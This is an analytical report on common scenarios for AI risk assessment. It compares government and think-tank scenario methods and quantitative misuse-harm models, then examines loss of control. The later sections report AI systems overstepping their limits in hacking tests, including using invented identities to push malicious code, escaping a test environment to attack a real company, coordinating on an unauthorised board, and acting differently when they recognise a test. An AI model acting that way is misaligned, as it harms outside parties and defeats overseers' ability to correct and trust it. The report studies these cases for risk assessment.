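| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most mental tasks | Mostly safe systems, but widespread job losses and profits that go abroad |
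| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | An arms race, and systems with concealed goals that control critical infrastructure |

The method dates from 2023, when GO-Science worked with more than 70 experts on an earlier set of scenarios. It chose five uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed self-contradictory combinations, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 version, GO-Science separated job losses from the spread of AI, which made six uncertainties, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. It rewrote every scenario and did not assign likelihoods.

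Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but they differ in who has the technology and whether defences keep up with attacks. Comparing them is useful because any extra harm in Open Frontier can't come from more capable AI. Climate researchers can make the same kind of comparison by combining one level of warming with two different societies. GO-Science leaves new UK government action out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against them, just as the SSPs leave out climate policy.

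The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, names the SSPs as one of the models for its scenarios because they combine stories about society with careful figures. For its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team removed the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the stories with the help of 20 outside experts. The result is five families of scenarios: a plateau, a world dominated by big companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a take-off.

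CFG left out some futures it considered plausible. For example, it excluded worlds in which powerful open-weight systems exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse mattered more for policy. The share of its scenarios that end badly is therefore not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it.

### Where the AI scenarios stop

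In climate research, separate teams turn a storyline into emissions and the emissions into warming. For AI, the people who write the story usually also supply the numbers. For each scenario, CFG estimates the computing power of the largest training run and a score on a set of AI research tasks. It assumes, for instance, that the computing power initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the plateau scenarios and 3.5-fold in the take-off ones, and that growth then slows. It presents its estimates as illustrations of the stories. No other team has independently calculated these quantities from the same stories as part of the project, so a reader can't tell how much the numbers depend on CFG's judgement. The OECD's task lengths follow a clearer rule but also come from a single team.

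All these numbers describe what AI can do or how much computing power it uses. Harm is mostly described in words, such as "widespread malicious use". CFG comes closest to putting a figure on it. One of its nine questions is whether safeguards can prevent misuse that would kill more than a million people, cause more than $100 billion of damage or shift an election result by more than 3 per cent. The damage figure is 100 times California's legal threshold for damage, and the death toll is 20,000 times its threshold for deaths. But the question has only a yes or no answer and doesn't specify who attacks, what they attack or how the damage comes about, so two assessors couldn't use it to check each other's estimates.

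GO-Science wants its scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for government departments, which is closer to how climate scientists use theirs. But it also asks policy teams to develop the scenarios into their own, more specific stories. If the health and interior ministries both started from Open Frontier, one might assume 20 extra ransomware attacks on hospitals a year and the other 200. Both numbers are consistent with widespread malicious use, and the tenfold gap between the ministries' estimates would come from a detail the scenario leaves open.

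An AI company about to release a system needs to know what today's criminals could do with it over the next few months, while these scenarios describe the world of 2030 for policy planners. They could still provide useful background, for example on how quickly open-weight systems catch up, but a company couldn't use one to calculate how much harm its finished system would cause.

AISI built the network range and also helped produce the government's scenarios. An official estimating the damage from AI-assisted attacks on hospitals could take a success rate from the range and a state of the world from the scenarios. The official would still have to decide who the attackers are, how many hospitals they attack, how well those hospitals defend themselves and how long patients go without care when an attack succeeds.

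## What would a common misuse scenario look like, worked through?

An estimate of the harm from attacks, with or without AI, combines three numbers:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, a tenth of them succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. An AI system could raise any of the three numbers. The uplift is the expected harm with the system minus the expected harm without it.

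*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that most published work on AI risk builds scenarios or estimates quantities, but not both. It treats a test score as an input to a risk model, not as its output.

### Six steps from a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine scenarios and estimates in six steps, which they adapted from industries such as nuclear power:

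1. Choose the scenarios. Assessors combine types of attacker, target and attack. In cybercrime this gives 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is plausible, resembles past attacks or covers the ways in which AI could help most.
2. Break each scenario into quantities. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of completing each necessary step, and the damage from a success.
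3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI. The evidence comes from crime statistics, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. These are usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because assessors can cheaply rerun them on every new system.
5. Estimate the uplift. Experts say how each quantity would change if attackers had a system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
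6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

In the second step, the chance that a whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps, each given that the earlier steps worked:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An attack with five steps that each work 80 per cent of the time succeeds 33 per cent of the time. If an AI system raises each step's success rate to 90 per cent, the attack succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, with success rates a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

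Splitting an attack into more steps shows where AI helps and makes each estimate easier to connect to a test. But experts may imagine different ways of carrying out the same step, so the product of their estimates may not describe any real attack. Each extra step also takes more of the experts' time. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when an expert can reasonably estimate each step.

They also tested whether expert review catches mistakes in a baseline. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and the errors were deliberate.

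In the fifth step, experts estimate how likely the attacker would be to complete a given step of the attack if a particular benchmark task were the hardest that the system could solve more than nine times out of ten. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produces a curve relating test score to risk.

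In the sixth step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Taking all the values from the same expert avoids mixing different experts' views in one calculation. The results support statements such as "we are 90 per cent confident that a system with this score would add more than $1 billion of damage a year".

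The method treats the number of attempted attacks as independent of their success rate, though more people will probably attempt attacks if they succeed more often. It also includes the experts' uncertainty about the average harm but not the full variation in harm from year to year, so it probably understates the risk of rare, extremely costly attacks.

### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps to nine scenarios. It describes attackers on a RAND scale from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable state agencies). The last column gives the estimated change in expected harm if attackers had full use of the best AI systems of autumn 2025, without safeguards.

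| Attacker level | Attack and target | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deceptive messages to organisations with money or valuable data | Largest increase |
| 2 | Data theft from similar organisations | Increase |
| 2 | Theft of access to their networks | Increase |
| 3 | Overloading of their online services | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Decrease |
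| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Increase |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Increase |
| 5 | Espionage against governments and similar targets | Decrease |

A second calculation, which assumed a future system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, gave considerably higher harm overall. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single factor explained the increases, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor. The two ransomware scenarios gave no clear sign that AI leads criminals to move from small firms to large ones.

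Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each combination of ten quantities and five benchmark tasks. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced estimates for all nine scenarios in the roles of five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

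The two decreases are probably at least partly artefacts of this procedure. In its explanations, the language model argued that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But it also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities such as damage, the mean of the fitted curve is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

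Suppose the most likely baseline damage from an attack is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $21 million and a mean of $5 million. An estimator thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million, but gives a range of only $1 million to $6 million. The mean falls to $2.8 million, so in the model, AI appears to make attacks less harmful. A common method therefore has to specify how estimators should treat the baseline's range as well as its most likely value.

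Human experts and the language model both assessed ransomware against small firms, so that scenario shows how far two methods can differ when everything else is the same. Their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of each other on average and never more than 15 per cent apart. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, the language model's estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The resulting increases in total harm differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Moderate disagreements can produce a gap this large because they multiply. If one estimator is 55 per cent lower than another on attackers, attempts and damage alike, its total is 0.45³, or 9 per cent, of the other's.

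Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their comparison is still useful for designing a common scenario, because the estimators largely agreed about how AI would change an attack's chance of success. They disagreed about how many criminals would attack and how much damage the attacks would do, two things that a test of an AI system can't measure.

### From a test result to billions of dollars

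Anterola and colleagues, who compared the companies' thresholds, used the same formula to translate cyber abilities into expected harm. They divided cybercrime into ten types, applied the formula to each, and added up the results. Their baseline was an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose figures for the ten types that add up to $500 billion.

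Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from ransomware and similar attacks on large organisations. In their baseline, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a system as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview leads to 10 per cent more attempts. They take the success rate of those extra attempts from AISI's network range, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 tries. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

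The $12 billion counts only the attempts that AI adds. If the gangs behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the system and also reached 60 per cent, the total would be 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $132 billion, and the extra harm would be $32 billion. Both readings fit the phrase "attackers with access to the system", so a shared scenario has to specify who uses the system.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that making Mythos Preview publicly available would cause $67.9 billion of extra harm a year across all ten types. About $50 billion of this comes from common, low-skill crime such as fraudulent emails, where the network range provides little evidence and the researchers rely on their own assumptions. When they use GPT-5.5's test success rate of 20 per cent, which is about a third as high, the total falls by only about a fifth, to $55.9 billion.

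Even the measured part, the success rate, is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimated chances for each step of such an attack, most of them from the ransomware scenario for small firms, and got 8.4 per cent, compared with 60 per cent from the range. The range starts with the AI system already inside an undefended network, while the 8.4 per cent includes getting in. Using the lower figure would cut the harm from ransomware and data theft attacks on large organisations from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

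How a developer releases a system matters far more in these calculations than which of the two systems it releases. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm under public access by an exposure factor for each form of release.

| Form of release | Exposure compared with public access | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Download by anyone (open weights) | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public online access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
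| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Almost 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Nobody has measured these factors. The figure for vetted users depends on how many criminals could pass the checks, use a stolen account or trick the system into helping. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat that figure as a target for auditors. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access.

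The firmest conclusion is that public access to such a system would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Even at the lowest baseline of $100 billion, the extra harm is $13.6 billion, so the assumed uplift would have to be almost fourteen times too high for the conclusion to fail. The calculation leaves out AI that helps defenders, but cutting the harm from low-skill crime by three-quarters would still leave $30.7 billion.

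The common threshold they propose for companies doesn't depend on any of the dollar figures. A system would cross it by completing the network range at a non-zero rate, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. To guard against a lucky result, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success always meets that condition, whether the evaluators make 10 attempts or 1,000. A stricter rule would need a minimum rate, such as 5 per cent.

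### Why there is no number for biological weapons

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties as the unit of harm, but they don't put numbers into it. Researchers can use police records, company reports and practice networks to correct a wrong estimate of cybercrime. For sophisticated modern biological attacks, the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed a success rate and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each number, but there is no record of outcomes to check the estimates against.

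Tests also cover the stages of such an attack unevenly. Some stages depend mostly on knowledge, where leading systems already score near the top of some tests. Others depend on materials and practical skill, which few tests measure. The chances of success at each stage multiply, so it matters which stages an AI system helps with. Suppose a process has three stages with chances of 50, 10 and 10 per cent, so that it succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time. An AI system that makes the first stage certain doubles the total to 1 per cent, while one that raises each of the other two to 20 per cent quadruples it to 2 per cent.

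The weakest stage therefore limits how much a knowledgeable assistant can add. But Anterola and colleagues warn that this limit may not last, because laboratory automation and biological design software are making the practical stages easier. Simply multiplying the stage probabilities also understates the risk when attackers have several routes through a stage.

The trials that come closest to measuring the whole process give mixed results. In a 2024 experiment, RAND found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of people with and without help from a language model. In Anthropic's own trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the changes from model to model may be due to chance.

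Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future threshold could use the ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it, for instance a doubling, as long as the gain comes from the practical stages. Assessors don't need to know how many people would try or how many would die to use this ratio. They could therefore use a common biological scenario to compare systems before anyone can say how much harm to expect.

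### What the scenario must fix

A reference scenario has to settle the assumptions that would otherwise differ between assessors for reasons unrelated to their AI systems. The middle column of this table describes an invented scenario.

| Element | Invented scenario | Why it has to be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Criminal groups of about five people with general computer skills, $10,000 and three months | "Low-skilled" and "well-resourced" can mean almost anyone |
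| Type of target | Companies with fewer than 250 employees and ordinary security | The estimated uplift for ransomware differs between small and large firms |
| Safeguards | Those of the released product, switched on | A test with safeguards off measures what the system can do, not what customers can get from it |
| Release conditions | Anyone can buy access online | Estimated harm differs more than 400-fold between open weights and vetted users |
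| Baseline year | 2024, with no help from AI: 1,000 attempts, 10 per cent success, $1 million per success | Later baselines may already include the effects of earlier AI systems |
| Unit of harm | Victims' direct losses over one year, in 2024 dollars | Estimates of cybercrime differ widely depending on what they count |

The first row covers most of the six attributes that Zhang wants assessors to specify. The last row matters because two assessors who agreed on everything else could still differ thirtyfold if they used different totals. Crime victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion worldwide estimate. The larger figure also counts crimes not reported to the FBI and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property.

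Assessors should still choose which tests to run, how to turn a test result into a chance of success, and how much uncertainty to assign. If the scenario prescribed the success rate with the AI system, every assessor would get the same answer, just as climate models would if the protocol prescribed the amount of warming. Prescribing one benchmark for many years would also fail. When Murray and colleagues made their cyber estimates, the best system solved 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, one of their two benchmarks. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because leading systems were solving about 93 per cent.

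It is harder to decide whether the scenario should fix the number of attempts made with AI or leave assessors to estimate it. The number depends partly on the system, since a cheap and easy tool would attract more criminals, but no test of the system can measure it. Assessors could do both, as climate modellers do with carbon dioxide in the Medium scenario. One estimate would fix attempts at the baseline, to compare the systems' effect on success. In the other, assessors would estimate the attempts themselves, which would add their views of how criminals respond.

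### Two invented systems and two methods

Suppose two developers use this scenario to assess their systems, X and Y. All the numbers are invented. Tests show that X would raise the success rate from 10 to 12 per cent and Y would raise it to 13 per cent. Method A assumes that criminals still make 1,000 attempts a year. Method B assumes that AI makes attacks so much easier that criminals make 1,500.

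Under method A, system X leads to $120 million of harm (1,000 × 0.12 × $1 million), $20 million more than the baseline. Under method B, it leads to $180 million (1,500 × 0.12 × $1 million), $80 million more than the baseline. The same calculation for system Y gives the rest of the table.

| Extra harm a year | System X | System Y | Y compared with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, 1,000 attempts | $20 million | $30 million | 1.5 times |
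| Method B, 1,500 attempts | $80 million | $95 million | 1.2 times |

If X's developer uses method A and Y's developer uses method B, the public sees $20 million and $95 million, so Y appears almost five times as dangerous as X. If both developers used the same method, whether A or B, Y would appear at most one and a half times as dangerous.

If the developers swap methods, X's developer reports $80 million and Y's developer reports $30 million. X now appears more than two and a half times as dangerous as Y, even though it helps criminals less. Both developers have used the same attacker, target, baseline and unit of harm, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

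Y adds more harm than X under both methods, and that ranking is more dependable than any of the dollar figures. It would hold for any number of attempts, provided the number was the same for both systems. But if X were cheaper and attracted 9 per cent more attempts than Y, X would lead to more harm. The ranking therefore depends on the two systems having similar prices and safeguards.

### Every method on every system

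When climate models run the same scenario, a gap between their results can be traced to the models once chance is averaged out, because they all describe the same planet. AI developers assess different systems, so even with a shared scenario, a gap between their results could come from either the systems or the assessment methods.

The reported estimates of $20 million and $95 million differ by $75 million, and dividing that gap between the systems and the methods takes all four numbers in the table. Changing the system first, from X to Y under method A, adds $10 million, and then changing the method adds $65 million. In the other order, changing the method adds $60 million and changing the system adds $15 million. Averaged over the two orders, the systems account for $12.5 million and the methods for $62.5 million, or five-sixths of the gap. Murray and colleagues used the same kind of average,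 called a Shapley value, to divide the estimated uplift among attackers, attempts, success and damage.

Filling in the whole table takes more work as more developers join. Five developers with five methods would need 25 assessments. Each developer could instead assess its own system and one shared system, for ten assessments in total. Suppose the shared system, Z, raises the success rate to 11 per cent. Method A gives total harm of $120 million for X and $110 million for Z, a ratio of 1.09. Method B gives $195 million for Y and $165 million for Z, a ratio of 1.18. The number of attempts cancels out of each ratio, and the ratios correctly show Y as slightly more dangerous than X.

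The shortcut fails if developers report only the extra harm. X adds twice as much as Z under method A ($20 million against $10 million), while Y adds only about one and a half times as much as Z under method B ($95 million against $65 million), so X appears more dangerous than Y. The shortcut also fails if method B assumes that better systems attract more criminals, because the number of attempts no longer cancels out. If the differences between methods aren't known in advance, the safest plan is to apply every method to every system.

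With the six-step method, once experts have estimated the curve from test score to risk, an assessor can apply it to a competitor's system that has a score on the same test. A developer would then need its rival's test results but not access to the rival's system. The scores have to come from the same version of the test with the same computing budget, and the systems have to be within the range the curve covers.

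Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's comparison of company ratings is a precedent for this kind of calculation. They divided the disagreement between rating agencies into three parts: scope (the choice of attributes to assess), measurement (the use of different indicators for the same attribute) and weight (the importance of each attribute in the overall rating).

In AI risk assessment, scope would be the set of attackers and types of harm that a company considers, and a reference scenario would give every company the same scope. But scope explained only 38 per cent of the disagreement between the rating agencies, so 62 per cent would have remained even if they had all assessed the same attributes. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon could calculate these shares only because the agencies had rated many of the same companies.

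## Can loss of control be written as a common scenario?

A misuse scenario starts from a human attacker. With loss of control, the hazard is the AI system's own conduct, so a scenario can fix only the circumstances and has to leave that conduct open. This should make assessment easier in one respect, because testers can count how often a system oversteps its limits, whereas no test can measure how many criminals will attempt an attack. But assessors don't agree on what to count, have few past cases for comparison, and can't be sure that a system behaves the same way outside a test.

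### What counts as loss of control

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions of loss of control from laws, research agendas and expert statements and found no consensus. One of these definitions comes from the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) kept the previous year's definition nearly unchanged. The table paraphrases it and three others.

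| Definition | What counts as loss of control | Can people regain control? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, United States Senate | Any of several kinds of behaviour, such as acting against instructions, going beyond the intended scope or undermining a shutdown | Not mentioned |
| RAND report on emergency preparedness | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Not mentioned |
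| Statement by experts meeting in Shanghai, 2025 | One or more systems operate outside anyone's control and pose catastrophic and existential risks | Not mentioned |
| Singapore Consensus | Advanced systems come to operate outside human control | No clear path to doing so |

The two definitions with the broadest backing also differ. The International AI Safety Report, which 29 governments support, describes a loss with no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice doesn't imply that the loss is permanent. Researchers also disagree about how capable the system has to be. Some reserve the term for systems more intelligent than people, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

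These differences would change an official count of incidents. In July 2026 an AI system in a British government test attacked a real software project without being asked to, and the testers shut it down within about an hour of noticing. This is loss of control under the Senate bill, because the system went beyond its intended scope, but not under the Singapore definition, because the testers had a clear way to regain control and used it. The choice of definition matters because the bill would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is, and California already requires developers to report it as a "critical safety incident".

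Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. They placed 12 published scenarios on two scales, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact, but two assessors who both label a scenario "deviation" at least know they are discussing the same sort of event. The July test would count as a deviation.

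### Sudden and gradual loss

A scenario also has to specify how control is lost. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps each from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a system with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of the biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin groups sudden loss of control with weapons and cyberattacks, the risks for which developers usually test their systems' abilities. Sudden loss of control suits a reference scenario because the system escapes its operators' control at a specific moment, and assessors can agree on what that moment looks like.

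Gradual loss of control has no such moment. Casper and Mindermann describe it as a process in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. If a government agency hands over to AI systems 15 per cent of the decisions its staff still make each year, people make only about 20 per cent of the decisions after ten years, yet no single year stands out. An assessor who thinks control is lost when people make fewer than half the decisions would date the loss to the fifth year, and one who sets the threshold at a tenth would date it to the fifteenth.

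A common scenario could set a threshold for gradual loss of control, but nobody could test a system against it, because the outcome depends on AI use across many organisations over many years. Gradual loss is better suited to a storyline like those of the SSPs, which analysts could then explore with models of the economy and government. The rest of this section covers sudden loss, where testers can at least observe how a system behaves.

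### What the Singapore Consensus asks of assessors

Casper and Mindermann divide the assessment of loss of control into capabilities and propensities. The relevant capabilities are those a system could use to undermine control, such as planning and acting by itself, evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money or computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. Propensities concern how often and why a system uses these capabilities. Casper and Mindermann consider today's capabilities insufficient for loss of control, though in some tests systems have used the capabilities they have, for example to avoid being replaced.

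Assessing the risk of loss of control has been called "more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers have begun to measure component abilities, such as whether an AI system can copy itself to other machines or resist shutdown, but each result holds only for a particular system, set of tools, environment, task and budget. Tests may also miss a system's most harmful behaviour, so the worst they find is only a lower bound on what it might do.

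Casper and Mindermann want evaluation reports to record the system's version, its environment, the task, how testers drew out its abilities, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the behaviour to a risk. They also call for clear red lines that testers can apply in practice. These items make up most of what a reference scenario would contain. But they don't ask assessors to make the same choices, so two well-documented assessments could still be impossible to compare.

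### Seven systems on two practice networks

In July 2026, AISI came close to running a common experiment on conduct, though its aim was to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven AI systems on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the systems had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools and, as usual in its cyber tests, switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Ordinary customers can't get the systems in this configuration.

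In 10 of the runs, systems acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs affected, and the rest of the table follows from AISI's figures.

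| System | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other systems together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. If the two systems were equally prone to overstep and every run was independent, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Counting actions instead of runs makes Mythos 5 look more than eight times as prone to overstep as GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is a less fair comparison because most of Mythos 5's actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

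But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. If four of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong did so only for this reason, excluding them leaves 5 of 39 runs against 1 of 35. Chance would produce a gap like that about 13 per cent of the time.

AISI also made mistakes in some of the task instructions, which led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make systems more likely to overstep, although some runs went wrong with correct instructions too. Two identical systems might overstep in 5 per cent of ordinary runs and 30 per cent of runs with faulty instructions. If 60 per cent of the first system's runs had faulty instructions and only 10 per cent of the second's did, the first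 would overstep in 20 per cent of its runs and the second in 7.5 per cent, so the first would look almost three times as dangerous.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI hasn't established that the two systems ran under matching conditions, and calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate". AISI itself doesn't present the numbers as a comparison. The clean record of the other five systems is also weak evidence, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A system that overstepped in a fifth of its runs would still have a 13 per cent chance of completing nine without incident.

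The experiment shows that systems from two developers can do this without being told to deceive anyone. It also suggests that Mythos 5 is more prone to it than the other system. Anthropic's later tests support the view that Mythos 5 is unusually reckless, but Anthropic compared it only with its other systems.

### Replaying the same incident

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures, in which a system fails to act as intended and respect its limits, had contributed to the incident. Anthropic took the record of the incident and had Mythos 5 and three newer systems continue from the same point many times, much as a climate centre starts its CO2-quadrupling experiment from the control run. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* and IT之家's *Anthropic 亮出未发布 AI 模型*, a Chinese news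 report, give the results.

| System | Replays that launched the attack | Replays that stopped unprompted once the attack was under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 83% | None |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0–13% | About 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0–13% | 10% |
| Unreleased research system | 0–13% | 62–67% |

All three newer systems rarely launched the attack, but once it had begun, Mythos 5.1 almost never stopped by itself, while the research system stopped in most replays. A scenario that tested only whether a system starts an attack would miss this difference. The newer systems stopped in 95 to 100 per cent of replays when Anthropic added information, for instance that the maintainer was a real person. AISI found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged such warnings and carried on.

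Anthropic cautions that the newer systems were continuing a record written by another system, so they may have behaved differently than they would have on their own. Similarly, a climate model started from another model's ocean drifts until it settles into its own climate. The replays also covered only Anthropic's systems. Outside testers could extend them to other developers, but only with permission. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

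### When a system recognises a test

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer systems behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two explanations are better training and awareness of being tested. If the reason is awareness of being tested, the improvement could disappear in real use.

Recognising a test can also make a system look worse than it is. In September Anthropic published tests that recreated several real incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer systems did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have held back if the target had been real.

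The rate that testers observe therefore mixes two kinds of run:

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here, s is the share of runs in which the system treats its surroundings as a test, a is how often it oversteps in those runs, and b is how often it oversteps when it treats them as real. If s is one half, a system that oversteps in 20 per cent of the runs it treats as tests, and in none of the others, scores 10 per cent. A system that oversteps in 20 per cent of the runs it treats as real, and in none of the others, also scores 10 per cent. In real use, the first system would never overstep, while the second would overstep in one task out of five.

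Testers can't simply sort the runs by what the system writes about its situation. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked computers on the open internet. Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, but Mythos 5 still took harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the system that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to judge the setting real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

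AI systems can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and this already limits outside assessments. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 4.6 often mentioned being tested, and that Apollo concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the system's alignment. Climate models don't have this problem, since they calculate the same result whatever the purpose of the run.

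### The Hugging Face intrusion as an anchor

The historical run compares climate models with a past that scientists observed independently of the models. The best candidate for a similar anchor in AI is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that the campaign lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services.

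The record is unusually good because OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published an independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July. In the AISI test, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and testers noticed it on 28 July. Scenario designers can use these delays to choose a realistic standard of oversight.

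It is harder to estimate a probability from the Hugging Face intrusion. The historical climate run covers 172 years of measurements, but the intrusion happened once, and investigators studied it because it happened. Nobody can tell from one case whether the same set-up would produce an intrusion in 5 per cent of attempts or 90 per cent.

Adding the other known incidents doesn't help much, because the rate depends on what counts as an opportunity. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or one in 12. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought a system could have reached the internet, and found six runs where the system had attacked real organisations, or one in 23,500. It later found a seventh run and widened the search to about 481 million records of all kinds, bringing the rate to one in 69 million. The standards for what to report also differed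 across the three searches. None of these figures is a baseline for ordinary use, because the incidents happened in hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off.

Even the agents' motive is uncertain. Thubron says they wanted to steal the answers to a test, whereas METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked. A scenario based on the event would have to give the agents a task without assuming either explanation.

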